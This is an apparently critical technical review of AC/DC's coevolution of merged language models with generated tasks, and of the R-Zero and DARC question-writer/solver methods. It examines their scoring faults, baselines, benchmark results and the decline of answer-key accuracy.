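AC/DC can also weight each task by the share of current models that fail it, so that harder tasks count more. Two of the three models fail task 5, while only one fails each of the others, so task 5 counts double. Model 3's score then rises to about 42, and model 2's stays at 0.

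The main text instead describes a measure based on the distance between two models' skill vectors, which would normally count every task on which their results differ, whichever model passes. Models 2 and 3 would then score 20 and 90, so their order would stay the same. But a model that failed all five tasks would score 60, well ahead of model 2, because failing a task that others pass also counts as a difference. Under the appendix's one-sided rule it would score 0, which makes much more sense if the goal is a capable group.

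The one-sided rule has weaknesses of its own. It compares each model only with models that pass strictly more tasks, so an exact copy of model 3 would also score 30. With room for three models, the rule as printed would keep model 3 and its copy and drop model 2. The rule also compares models only in pairs, so a model can score well if each stronger model fails some task it passes, even if the stronger models together pass all of those tasks.

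The rule does protect weak models that later prove useful. In one Qwen2 run, a model passed 47.6% of the active tasks, compared with 52.8% for its better parent. It survived anyway, and one of its descendants was among the eight models the developers selected at the end.

### From one seed task to its children

AC/DC starts with a few seed tasks. One is a word problem: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The scoring function accepts only the whole number 72.

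The tasks have the same format as ACD's task families. AC/DC adds a tool for running code that a model writes, so a task can require a working program and test it on several inputs.

To make a new task, AC/DC picks a parent and three other tasks at random from the active ones. The task writer is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size of the 7-billion-parameter models it tests. It receives the parent's code, summaries of the other three tasks and one of three instructions, depending on the parent's pass rate. Here are some invented children of the clips problem:

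| Parent's difficulty | Instruction | Possible child |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | Write a related task that is much harder | In June, Natalia sold a third more clips than in April and May combined, and customers returned one in eight of June's clips. How many did she sell in the three months, after returns? |
| Too hard | Write a related task that is much easier | Natalia sold 48 clips in April and 24 in May. How many did she sell altogether? |
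| About right | Write something new | Write a Python function that takes April's sales and returns the total for April and May, if May's sales are half of April's. |

The instruction for harder tasks suggests deeper reasoning, more constraints, more advanced concepts, or greater precision or detail in the answer. The last suggestion is risky for a test, because asking for more detail in an arithmetic task will lower the pass rate but may not require any more skill at arithmetic. For the "something new" instruction, AC/DC chooses at random between two versions, one asking for a different kind of task and the other for a variation that goes beyond the parent task.

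The settings include a "task difficulty threshold" of 0.5. A single cut-off divides tasks into two groups, but AC/DC has three instructions. Neither the paper nor the setup guide for the project's code, Sakana AI's *AC/DC*, explains how the system identifies the middle group. One cut-off would be enough for an experiment in which the developers switched off the instruction to write easier tasks. A normal run could use a band of acceptable pass rates around 0.5.

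The width of that band matters because too narrow a band would lead the system away from tasks that already separate its models well. If any pass rate above 0.5 counted as too easy, a task that nine of the 16 models passed and seven failed would get a harder child. That task already makes 9 × 7 = 63 of the distinctions that de Jong and Pollack count, and the most any task could make among 16 models is 64.

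### Checking the child

Suppose 14 of the 16 models pass the clips problem, so the writer produces the harder child about June's sales. AC/DC first applies ACD's novelty check, but the judge compares the child with the three most similar tasks ever accepted, rather than five. The judge might well reject another sum about clips.

This check relies on the wording of the tasks. ACD tested only one model, so it had little else to compare tasks by, but AC/DC has results from 16 models. If the same models pass the June problem and a problem about apples, the second task adds nothing to a comparison of those models. Enhanced POET would have counted two obstacle courses with matching results as the same. AC/DC does not compare tasks this way, although it compares models by their results in every generation.

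Next, the writer tries to solve its own task, and AC/DC runs the scoring function on the answer. April and May come to 72 clips, June adds 96 and 12 are returned, so the answer should be 156. If the program crashes, the writer gets the error message and tries to fix the problem. It also looks for other faults, as in ACD, and can revise the task up to three times.

The writer doesn't have to get the answer right, because its instructions allow failure on a task that is valid but difficult. A correct answer also wouldn't prove that the task was valid, since the writer may have repeated its own mistake.

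Finally, the current models attempt the task. If at least one passes, AC/DC adds the task to the archive. If they all fail, AC/DC replaces it with the original clips problem.

This last step catches errors that the writer misses. If the scoring function expected 168 because the writer forgot the returns, a model that calculated 156 would fail. The task would survive only if some model made the same mistake as the writer.

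### Faults that got through

AC/DC's developers print ten generated tasks as examples, and at least three have faulty scoring.

One task is to name the logical fallacy in an argument such as "If you're not with us, you're against us." It includes an answer template in which every line starts with a dash, beginning with "- Fallacy:". But the scoring function accepts only lines that start with the word itself, so a model will fail if it copies the template exactly but can pass if it leaves out the dashes.

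The filter for unsolved tasks can't catch this fault, because a single model that ignores the template can solve the task and keep it in the archive. Dominated Novelty Search may then make things worse by crediting that model with a rare ability if most of the stronger models follow the template.

Another task is to simplify expressions such as (x + 3)(x − 3). The scoring function simplifies the model's answer before comparing it with the correct one, so a model can pass by copying the expression it was given. The pass rate could therefore be high even if none of the models can do any algebra.

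In the third, models write a program to find the longest sequence of letters that appears in the same order in two lists. In one version, the lists are ABCDE and EDCBA, and the expected answer is ABCDE. The correct answer is a single letter, because any two letters appear in opposite orders in the two lists, so no correct program can pass this version. The same task family contains another version without this error, which may be how the task got past the filter.

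The template makes a task look harder than it is, the copying loophole makes one look easier, and the wrong answer makes one impossible to pass. AC/DC uses the resulting pass rates as measures of difficulty when choosing what kind of child task to write next.

### Active tasks and the global archive

These are the main settings for a run:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Generations | 50 |
| Active models | 16 |
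| New models per generation | 8 |
| Active tasks | up to 250 |
| Generations between task updates | 5 |
| Task difficulty threshold | 0.5 |
| Maximum length of a model's answer | 512 tokens |

A token is a word or part of a word, so 512 tokens is roughly 400 words, including the model's reasoning. The models answer at a temperature of 0, so they always choose the most likely next token. This removes most of the random variation between attempts, but a pass can still depend on a small detail of the wording.

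In one run, the task writer produces about 2,000 tasks, of which AC/DC accepts about half. The run takes about 324 GPU hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) and leaves about 80 saved models. That is about four GPU hours per model, which the developers compare with the 100 to 100,000 that further training of a 7-billion-parameter model can take. Their figure includes running the task writer but not training the seeds, the models from which merging starts.

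AC/DC keeps two collections of tasks. The *active archive* holds the 250 or so newest tasks, which determine the models' skill vectors and therefore which models survive. The *global archive* holds every task that AC/DC has accepted. During the run, the system uses this archive only to check whether a proposed task is new.

Testing eight new models on the smaller set of 250 tasks takes 2,000 attempts per generation, or 100,000 over the whole run. Using 1,000 tasks throughout would take four times as many. AC/DC also has to retest the surviving models whenever the tasks change, so that it can compare them with new models on the same tasks.

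But replacing the active tasks changes the test over time. Each update adds about 100 new tasks, so after roughly a dozen generations the active archive may contain few of its original tasks, and equal scores in generations 10 and 40 may come from almost entirely different tests.

The population can also lose old abilities without anyone noticing, as in de Jong's archives that discard easy tests. Once newer tasks have replaced the clips problem, a model that can't do simple sums could survive if it does well on everything else.

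As a safeguard, AC/DC saves copies of its models every five generations. At the end of the run, it tests the saved models on the whole global archive and selects a small group, usually three or eight, with the highest Coverage. This can bring back an early model that can still do sums. Every saved model takes the same 1,000 or so tasks, so early and late models can be compared directly on their final test scores, but not on their scores during the run.

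The final test may allow longer answers, however. In the code's setup guide, Sakana AI gives an example command that allows 1,024 tokens per answer, twice the limit during evolution. A model could therefore pass a task at the end that it failed earlier only because it reached the token limit.

### Discarding the tasks that no model can solve

Discarding unsolved tasks makes sense for AC/DC. A task that all 16 models fail takes up one of the 250 active places without helping to choose between the models, and too many such tasks would cause disengagement. A task that every model passes is just as uninformative, but AC/DC has no similar rule against those, so they stay until newer tasks replace them.

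The rule seriously limits the archive's use for measurement. At least one model could pass each task when it was added, so the archive can't show how far the models are from solving tasks that none of them can solve.

A run with models that can barely add could have almost the same Coverage as a run with models that can do university mathematics. Suppose each task in both runs has had at least one model that could solve it. If we could test every model that ever took part, Coverage would be close to 100% in both runs. We would have to read the tasks to find out that the first archive contained easy sums and the second contained difficult proofs.

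Humanity's Last Exam used the opposite filter, which left models plenty of room to improve but made expert review necessary. AC/DC does not need experts, partly because it discards the tasks that would most need their review.

This also hides information about the models' limits. Suppose the writer makes 100 harder tasks in generation 10, and the models can solve at least one version of 60 of them. In generation 40 it makes another 100, and the models can solve at least one version of only 20. The drop would suggest that the models were reaching their limit or that the writer was making more mistakes. But the archive would show only the 60 solved tasks and then the 20, not how many were written. The developers report about 1,000 rejected tasks, but that figure combines tasks rejected for poor quality with tasks rejected for lack of novelty, so it can't be used to work out the share that the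 models solved.

The length limit makes the boundary even harder to interpret. If a correct solution to the June problem took 600 tokens, every model would reach the 512-token limit before finishing, and AC/DC would discard the problem as impossible, even if a model could have solved it with a slightly higher limit.

When a task is too hard, AC/DC goes back to its parent task, and no later model attempts the harder one. AC/DC could instead keep some of these tasks in a separate archive that doesn't affect selection. The task writer already tries to solve every task, so the system could save those that the writer solves and all the smaller models fail. Some would still be faulty, because the writer can make the same mistake in a task and in its solution, and people would need to check at least a sample. Later models could then attempt the rest. If one solved a task that every earlier model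 had failed, that would be much clearer evidence of progress than solving a task that some model could already solve.

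## What the AC/DC experiments show

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* evaluates AC/DC's final groups of three or eight models on eight established benchmarks that the system had not optimised for. MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH cover general knowledge, graduate-level science and reasoning puzzles. GSM8K and Minerva MATH cover maths, and HumanEval and MBPP cover coding.

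The main result is that groups of eight evolved models had higher Coverage than a single model several times their size, in all four main model families. How impressive this is depends on what else could have produced the same Coverage.

### More models mean more attempts

A group gets credit for a question if any of its models answers correctly, but the large model answered each question only once. Extra attempts raise Coverage even if every model in the group is the same. Suppose a small model has a 20% chance of getting each question right. A group of eight copies, answering independently, would produce at least one correct answer 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). The group would have higher Coverage than a large model that is right 60% of the time, but someone who needed a single answer would do much better with the large model.

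The developers therefore included baselines that also get several attempts. One takes eight random samples from the general assistant that served as a seed model. Another, which appears only in the appendix, takes eight samples from the three seed models: three from the general assistant, three from the coding expert and two from the maths expert. These are the average Coverage scores on the eight benchmarks:

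| Family | Large model, one answer | General model, eight samples | Three seed models, eight samples | Eight AC/DC models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 61.3% | 71.2% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.3% | 77.3% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 47.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 60.4% |

Eight samples from one small model beat the large model in every family, by 6 to 10 points. Most of AC/DC's lead over the large models therefore comes from having eight attempts. Compared with repeated sampling, evolution added 0.6 points for Qwen2.5, 1.5 for Qwen3 and 7.0 for DeepSeek, while the evolved Qwen2 models did slightly worse.

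Sampling from the three seed models, without any evolution, beat AC/DC in all three Qwen families. The developers object that the split of three, three and two samples is arbitrary. They also chose it knowing that the coding models did better on the benchmarks than the maths models, which gave this baseline an advantage. Their other objection is that choosing experts by hand doesn't scale, but AC/DC starts from the same three hand-picked models, so it also needs someone to find them.

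The Qwen3 gap depends on a single benchmark, MBPP, where the seed models scored 95.4%, AC/DC 86.0% and the large model 83.8%. Without MBPP, AC/DC would lead by about half a point. The Qwen2 gap of 2.7 points is more reliable.

DeepSeek is the clear success. With one answer from each model, the three seed models solved 55% of the GSM8K problems, while three evolved models solved 84%. The DeepSeek coding expert has "base" in its name, which suggests it wasn't trained to follow instructions, so the seed models may have had skills they couldn't use well on their own. Merging may have combined the maths expert's skill with the general model's ability to follow instructions.

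With only three models, AC/DC beat three samples of the general model by 9.4 points for DeepSeek and by about half a point for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. It lost by about half a point for Qwen2.

When the developers pool the four families, their significance tests show a reliable lead for AC/DC over eight samples of the general model, but not over eight samples of the three seed models (p = 0.13). These tests measure how much the results vary from one benchmark to another, not how much they would change if the developers ran AC/DC again.

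### Short answers

The large models had another disadvantage. The developers removed the answer options from the four multiple-choice benchmarks, because a group could otherwise cover every option by guessing. Each written answer could be at most 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and a language model judged it against the answer key.

With this limit, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.0% on GPQA and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.3%. On the original version, they scored 10.7% and 8.5%, well below the 25% or so expected from random guessing among its four options. A model without the relevant knowledge should still score near chance, so many of their answers were probably unfinished or in the wrong format.

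The four maths and coding benchmarks had a higher limit of 2,048 tokens. In every Qwen family, the group of three evolved models and the large model had average scores on these benchmarks within 0.6 points of each other. Nearly all of the groups' lead over the large Qwen models came from the tests with the 256-token limit.

AC/DC's models evolved under a limit of 512 tokens, which favours models that answer briefly. When the developers shortened the limit for maths and coding as well, AC/DC's average lead over the large models grew by 4.3 points with three models and 5.7 with eight. They reasonably present this as a way to evolve models for a particular use, but it also means the comparison partly measures how briefly models answer.

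The project page for *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* also highlights that AC/DC's groups can surpass GPT-4o. The groups of eight beat it by 2 to 11 points in the three Qwen families, but the DeepSeek group was 8 points behind. GPT-4o answered only once, and eight samples from each general Qwen model also beat it. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest.

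### Picking one answer

Coverage shows whether any answer in the group is correct, but a user usually needs to know which one to trust. The developers therefore tested *best-of-N* selection, in which an automatic method picks one of the N answers. For multiple-choice questions, a language model compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For maths, it received all the answers at once. For code, a separate model scored each answer, and the highest-scoring one was selected.

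| Family | Large model, one answer | General model, best of eight | AC/DC, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 66.8% | 64.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.3% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.0% | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 53.9% | 50.9% | 58.8% |

AC/DC's wide lead over the large models has mostly disappeared, except over DeepSeek. Based on the differences the developers report, GPT-4o averages about 73.4%, higher than all four groups.

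These averages use the original multiple-choice questions, so they can't be compared directly with the Coverage scores. The four maths and coding benchmarks are the same in both cases. On those, at least one of the eight evolved Qwen2.5 models was right 88.9% of the time, but selection produced a correct answer only 79.5% of the time. The large model alone scored 85.9%.

The method of selection also weakens the claim that the group saves memory. The default judge in Sakana AI's code is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same large model that the Qwen2.5 group is compared with. Someone who has to run this 72-billion-parameter model to choose among the small models' answers could ask it the question directly.

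### When merging fails

AC/DC failed on Meta's Llama 3 models. Eight evolved models had a Coverage of 61.4%, compared with 65.5% for eight samples of the general model. Three evolved models had a Coverage of 53.2%, compared with 54.4% for the three seed models answering once each. Many of the merged models produced gibberish. The average Coverage gains in the main results leave out Llama 3. Including it would cut AC/DC's average lead over eight samples of the general model from 2.0 points to 0.8.

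The official Qwen2.5 general, coding and maths models also merged badly. The successful Qwen2.5 run used the official general model with maths and coding models that other people had fine-tuned.

To find out why, the developers measured how far apart the three seed models' parameters were and divided the smallest distance by the largest. A ratio near 0 means two of the models are much closer to each other than to the third, while a ratio near 1 means all three are about equally far apart. Merging worked for Qwen2 (0.05) and the successful Qwen2.5 set (0.10), and failed for Llama 3 (0.79) and the official Qwen2.5 set (0.83). But DeepSeek merged best despite a ratio of 0.64. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially one found after seeing the results. The developers also suggest a simpler warning sign, which is a large number of gibberish models in the first few generations.

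### Did changing the tasks help?

None of these comparisons tests coevolution itself. AC/DC might have done just as well by merging models and scoring them on tasks that never changed. The developers tried to check this with Qwen2.5, comparing a group from generation 5, just before the first task update, with groups from the end of two full runs:

| | Fixed tasks | Changing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 5 | 50 |
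| New models created | 40 | 400 |
| Coverage with three models | 60.16% | 60.27% |
| Coverage with eight models | 64.31% | 67.93% |

The gain of 3.6 points with eight models is larger than most of AC/DC's gains over repeated sampling. But the run with changing tasks also had 45 more generations to improve its models, and many more saved models to choose the final group from. Even on the original tasks, 360 more attempts at merging might have produced better models.

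The developers argue that progress would have stopped on fixed tasks. In a separate run on fixed benchmark questions, fewer and fewer new models entered the population, whereas AC/DC kept accepting new ones. This is weak evidence because changing the tasks also changes which models score well, so new models can keep replacing old ones without being better. The Nim strategies did this when they beat each other in a circle. A direct test would freeze the tasks at generation 5 and keep evolving the models until generation 50.

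With three models, the average barely moved because a 10.8-point fall on Minerva MATH offset an average rise of 1.9 points on the other six benchmarks in this comparison. The developers suspect that the early tasks were mostly about maths. If so, AC/DC may have lost some mathematical ability as it replaced those tasks, much as de Jong's archives could lose an ability after discarding the test for it. Chance is a less likely explanation, since the two full runs differed by only 1.9 points on Minerva MATH. With eight models, the score fell by 3.3 points and the two runs differed by 7.1, so the drop could easily be noise.

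Another experiment, with Qwen2 models, compared AC/DC with two methods that evolve models on fixed tasks: Dominated Novelty Search on its own, and CycleQD, the earlier Sakana AI system from which AC/DC takes its merging formula. Both methods used 200 questions, 50 each from GSM8K, MBPP and two sets of tasks for computer-using agents. On the seven benchmarks other than Minerva MATH, eight AC/DC models reached 69.0%, compared with 66.5% for Dominated Novelty Search and 65.4% for CycleQD. With three models, the scores were 60.8%, 60.2% and 59.9%, respectively.

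AC/DC did not train on benchmark questions, so these are good results. But it had more than 1,000 tasks on subjects from law to chemistry, while the other methods had 200 on a few subjects. A fixed set of tasks that large and varied might have worked just as well.

The developers also removed four parts of AC/DC, separately and together: mutation, the gibberish filter, the novelty check on tasks and the selection of models for diversity. Removing one part lowered the Coverage of eight Qwen2 models by between 0.4 points (the novelty check) and 1.2 points. Removing all four lowered it by 7.0 points. None of the experiments compared AC/DC with a version that kept writing new tasks but ignored pass rates, so they can't show whether adapting difficulty helped.

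### How the archive changed

In one run, the developers switched off the instruction to write easier tasks, so every child task was either harder than its parent or novel. Until about generation 35, most of the added tasks were harder. The share of harder tasks then fell, and at generation 45 AC/DC added 23 harder tasks and 48 novel ones.

The developers interpret this as the point where the tasks' difficulty caught up with the models' ability. AC/DC prompts for a harder child when the parent is too easy, so fewer such prompts would mean fewer active tasks were easy. This is plausible, but two other things could produce the same pattern. AC/DC discards any child that no model can solve, so it might still have been generating many harder tasks but rejecting more of them. A task with a faulty scoring function can also have a low pass rate even if the question is easy, so a build-up of faulty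 tasks would reduce the number that looked too easy.

To measure variety, the developers used the *Vendi score*, which is roughly the number of completely different tasks that a collection is equivalent to. A hundred copies of one task would score 1, and a hundred tasks with nothing in common would score 100. The archive's score kept rising, but more and more slowly. The developers point out that the score depends on embeddings, which can miss differences in meaning, and that AC/DC still added 71 tasks at generation 45, about as many as before. However, the only check that those tasks were new was a language model's comparison of each one with its three nearest neighbours.

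The seed tasks had a surprisingly large effect. AC/DC normally starts with four, one of which asks for a Python function that finds the first repeated character in a piece of text. Without this task, the eight Qwen2.5 models' Coverage on MMLU was 73.3%, compared with an average of 67.8% in two runs with all four. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, Coverage was lower without the task, at 90.2% instead of 93.3%.

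The main Qwen2.5 results come from the run without the coding seed task. With all four seed tasks, AC/DC would have scored lower than eight samples from the general model on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH, and only 0.1 points higher on GSM8K. Whether AC/DC beat repeated sampling on most of these benchmarks therefore depended on whether that one task was included.

Changing the task writer had a smaller effect. When the developers replaced Qwen2.5-72B with the newer and larger Qwen3-235B, the Coverage of eight Qwen2 models fell from 66.9% to 65.5%. The new writer often ran out of tokens before finishing a task's program, so it produced only 555 tasks instead of more than 1,000. The developers had also tuned their instructions for the old writer. A stronger model therefore won't necessarily improve the archive without further adjustments, but the result doesn't show that Qwen3 writes worse tasks.

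### Do archive scores predict benchmark scores?

For measurement, it matters whether models that do well on the evolved tasks also do well elsewhere. The developers tested this by choosing groups of eight saved models in three ways and comparing their Coverage on the benchmarks, averaged over the four main families:

| How the developers chose the eight models | Benchmark Coverage |
|---|---|
| At random | 65.7% |
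| Most archive tasks passed individually | 67.4% |
| Most archive tasks passed as a group | 68.2% |

Both ways of using the archive beat a random choice, so it clearly contains some useful information about the models. But a random choice will include some badly merged models, which almost any sensible test could exclude. Ranking good models is harder, and the developers did not compare the archive with an ordinary benchmark used for the same purpose.

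Results from different model families also give reason for caution, because the archive scores were a misleading guide to where evolution had helped most on the benchmarks. On the Qwen2 archive, the best merged model passed 61.3% of the tasks and the best seed model only 50.6%, but the Qwen2 group did worse on the benchmarks than repeated samples of the general model. On the DeepSeek archive, the best merged model did slightly worse than the best seed model, at 41.8% against 44.2%, but the DeepSeek group had by far the largest gains on the benchmarks. These results don't contradict each other, because the archive scores are for single models and the benchmark results are for a group's Coverage.

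The archives are also biased towards the merged models. A task could be added only if at least one model in the current population passed it, and models survived by doing well on such tasks.

### What the reviewers checked

Three expert reviewers judged 45 tasks from the archive, mixed with 49 benchmark questions, without knowing which were which. They rated 44 of the 45 archive tasks (97.8%) correct, 31 as unlike standard benchmark tasks, and 17 as creative. With a sample this small, the true share of incorrect tasks could be as high as about 12%.

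The more serious problem is that the study counted tasks as "correct" without checking their scoring functions. The guidelines asked whether a task was clear, consistent and possible to solve, and told reviewers to ignore "potential implementation details". A reviewer following them could correctly approve the instruction to simplify (x + 3)(x − 3) even though, as the previous section explained, a model can pass that task by copying the question. At least three of the ten tasks printed in the appendix have faulty scoring, so 97.8% probably greatly overestimates the share of valid tasks.

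The developers also report strong agreement between the reviewers, but each task apparently had only one reviewer, since there were 94 ratings for 94 tasks. The statistical test could therefore show only that the reviewers approved similar shares of different tasks, not that they would have agreed on the same task. Their views on creativity varied widely, with one reviewer calling 21% of the archive tasks creative and another 69%.

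Unusual tasks were not necessarily hard. The three best merged Qwen2.5 models passed an average of 77% of the 31 unusual tasks, compared with 63% of the whole archive.

### A false proof that passed

The developers print four tasks that at least one merged Qwen2.5 model passed and all three seed models failed. In one, the model correctly calculates the probability of drawing two red balls from a box, given that at least one is red. The other three answers have problems.

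One task gives contradictory statements about penguins and flight and asks for the most consistent conclusion. The model concludes that penguins have wings but also writes in its explanation that they don't. Another task asks for a sentence in the passive voice and mentions the past perfect tense. The developers credit the model with using that tense, but neither verb in its answer, "was written" or "would have been", is in the past perfect.

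The clearest error is in the model's proof of Bertrand's postulate, which states that for any whole number n greater than 1, there is a prime number between n and 2n. For n = 5, for example, the prime 7 lies between 5 and 10. The theorem is true, but the model's proof is not valid.

The proof uses factorials. The factorial n! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. The argument goes like this:

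1. Every prime up to n divides 2·n!.
2. No prime up to n can therefore divide 2·n! − 1, because dividing by any of them leaves a remainder.
3. So 2·n! − 1 must have a prime factor between n and 2n.

The first two steps are right. They show that every prime factor of 2·n! − 1 is greater than n, which is essentially Euclid's ancient argument that the primes never run out. But nothing in them says that any of these factors must be less than 2n, and the third step fails almost immediately:

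| n | 2·n! − 1 | Prime factors | Any between n and 2n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | no |
| 4 | 47 | 47 | no |
| 5 | 239 | 239 | no |

For n = 5, the number is 239, which is itself prime and far above 10.

The model writes the factorial ambiguously as "2n!", and at one point multiplies all the numbers up to 2n instead of stopping at n. This version is even worse because every prime up to 2n divides the larger product, so none of them divides that product minus 1. The prime factor that the proof needs therefore cannot exist for any n.

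AC/DC nevertheless recorded a pass, and the developers write that the model "correctly solves the task". The coding expert failed. It wrote a program that looks for primes between n and 2n for a few small values of n, and its answer stated that this was not a proof.

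## R-Zero and its successors, where a question writer is trained against a solver

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of the same language model and trains one to write maths questions and the other to answer them, without being given any questions or answers. It uses the solver's most common answer to each question as the answer key, whereas AC/DC's task writer has to supply a scoring function with every task, even if the function is sometimes wrong. Both of R-Zero's models also learn during the run, while AC/DC only merges and mutates its models and never changes its task writer.

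### How R-Zero works

In each round the question writer trains first, while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers every new question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the writer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree and 0 when all ten do. R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by similar wording, and a question whose group makes up a quarter of the batch loses 0.25 from its reward.

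Next, the writer stays fixed and produces 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and trains the solver to give the most common answer before the next round begins.

The 50% target has some theory behind it. Huang and colleagues cite a result in which the gap between the current solver and an ideal one is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half. But in that result p is the chance of earning the training reward, and R-Zero gives the reward for agreeing with the vote, whether or not the vote is right. These invented questions show the difference:

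| Question | The solver's ten answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What is 48,617 × 7,093? | five correct, five different wrong answers | 1 |
| How many whole numbers are there between 10 and 20? | five say 9, five say 11 | 1 |
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | five say 10 cents, three say 5 cents, two say 15 cents | 1 |

The multiplication is hard, and the solver can learn from it. The second question is ambiguous about whether to count 10 and 20 themselves, so training on it rewards whichever reading wins the vote. The third question is clear, but the most common answer is wrong (the ball costs 5 cents), so training reinforces the mistake.

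Huang and colleagues argue that the three-to-seven filter also removes bad questions, since low agreement often means a question is ambiguous. This works when the answers scatter widely, but a question with two natural readings tends to split the answers about evenly, which earns the writer its highest reward.

### What R-Zero gained, and what happened to its answer keys

R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, from 42.6% to 49.1% on seven maths benchmarks. The model's average on three general reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.3% to 31.2%, although it was trained only on maths.

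To find out how much the writer's training contributed, the researchers also trained solvers on questions from an untrained writer. The 4B model gained 2.4 points on the maths benchmarks this way, compared with about 7 with the trained writer. The 8B model gained 3.5 points, compared with 5.1. Most of the 8B model's improvement therefore didn't depend on a writer that adapted to it.

The answer keys got steadily worse. Huang and colleagues checked them in two separate analyses, treating the answers of GPT-4o in one and Google's Gemini in the other as correct:

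| Round | Key accuracy, judged by GPT-4o | Key accuracy, judged by Gemini | Maths average of the 4B solver after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5% |

The judges differ by up to 14 points, so the true level is uncertain, but both show a steep decline. As the questions get harder, the solver's vote is more often wrong, and the solver then trains on its own errors.

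Huang and colleagues doubt that inaccurate answer keys are the main reason the solver eventually got worse. A smaller 0.6B model peaked after the first round, when its key was still 71% accurate, while the 4B model kept improving until its key was only 49% accurate. The researchers suspect that models also lose variety and amplify their own biases when they train only on material they generated.

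Their figures fit the simpler explanation better than the paper suggests. The small model lost only 0.2 points in its second round, by which time the accuracy of its answer key had fallen to 53%. At all three model sizes, solvers gained 5 to 11 points in the first round, when the keys were about 70% accurate, and never more than 1.3 points in any later round. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the first round might bring the fastest gains whatever the keys' accuracy.

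Using one model as both question writer and solver made things worse. The accuracy of its answer keys fell from 63% to 33% in three rounds, and its maths score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The same risk arose in ACD, where GPT-4o answered its own tasks.

### Aiming at a moving target

Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, blame the instability partly on the writer's target, which moves every time the solver learns. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the solver's chance of success is a logistic function of its ability φ minus the question's difficulty τ:

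v = 1 / (1 + e^−(φ − τ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73%, and when it is one unit lower, 27%. The writer is trained to bring v as close to 50% as possible.

Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the typical question has a difficulty of 0.4. The questions are slightly too hard, so the writer lowers the difficulty to 0.3. Then the solver trains, and its ability rises to 1:

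| Difficulty | Chance of success before the solver trains | Chance of success after the solver trains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, before the writer's adjustment | 40% | 65% |
| 0.3, after the adjustment | 43% | 67% |

The adjustment brought the questions closer to 50% for the old solver but took them further away for the new one. Fan and colleagues prove that a small adjustment will backfire in this way whenever nearly all the questions have a difficulty between the solver's old ability and its new one. Neither random noise nor overly large steps cause the problem.

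The theorem covers only a single adjustment, though. In R-Zero, the solver stays fixed while the writer trains, and then learns from the writer's questions, so the adjustment does help at first. Once those questions have become too easy, the writer can change direction in the next round. The toy model explains why a writer might lag behind or waver, but not why a solver would get worse.

When Fan and colleagues reran R-Zero, the writer's questions got harder in the third round, easier for every solver in the fourth, and harder again in the fifth. They also treat the solvers' accuracy of only about 44% on questions aimed at them as a sign of instability, but accuracy can be below 50% even when the writer hits its target perfectly. The writer is trained to produce questions where the most common answer makes up 50% of a solver's answers. The share of correct answers can't be higher than that,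 and it will be lower if the most common answer is often wrong.

DARC's remedy is to separate the two kinds of training. The question writer gets a document and a target success rate T of 80%, 50% or 20%. If the original, untrained model succeeds at a rate of D, the writer's reward is

1 − |D − T|

A writer that aims for 20% and gets 50% therefore earns 0.7. If another model judges that the question isn't based on the document, the reward is −1. The trained writer produces all its questions in advance, and the solver works through them from easy to hard. A copy of the solver that can see the document votes on the answer key, and DARC discards questions on which the votes agree too little. The solver must then answer without the document.

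Fan and colleagues compared average scores on nine benchmarks. SPICE also writes questions from documents, but trains its writer and solver against each other. General-Reasoner learned from about 230,000 human-annotated examples.

| Model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | DARC | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 41.9% | 48.2% | 50.2% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.9% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
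| OctoThinker 8B | 24.6% | 35.2% | 38.4% | 40.6% | not reported |

SPICE is the fairest comparison because Fan and colleagues ran it on the same documents as DARC. DARC beats SPICE by 2.0 to 2.4 points, about half of its lead over R-Zero on the 4B model. Removing any one of DARC's main parts lowered the 4B model's score by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

The document improved the answer key less than one might expect. When the 4B model performed differently with and without the document, it did better with the document only 50.9% of the time. For documents longer than 5,000 tokens, this fell to 39.2%.

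DARC is stable largely because its question writer and solver no longer coevolve. It defines a hard question as one that the original model would get right about 20% of the time, and it has no way to write harder questions if the solver outgrows these. The fixed reference is an advantage for measurement because "hard" keeps the same meaning. DARC's medium questions were also harder than its easy ones for several other models, and its hard questions were harder still.

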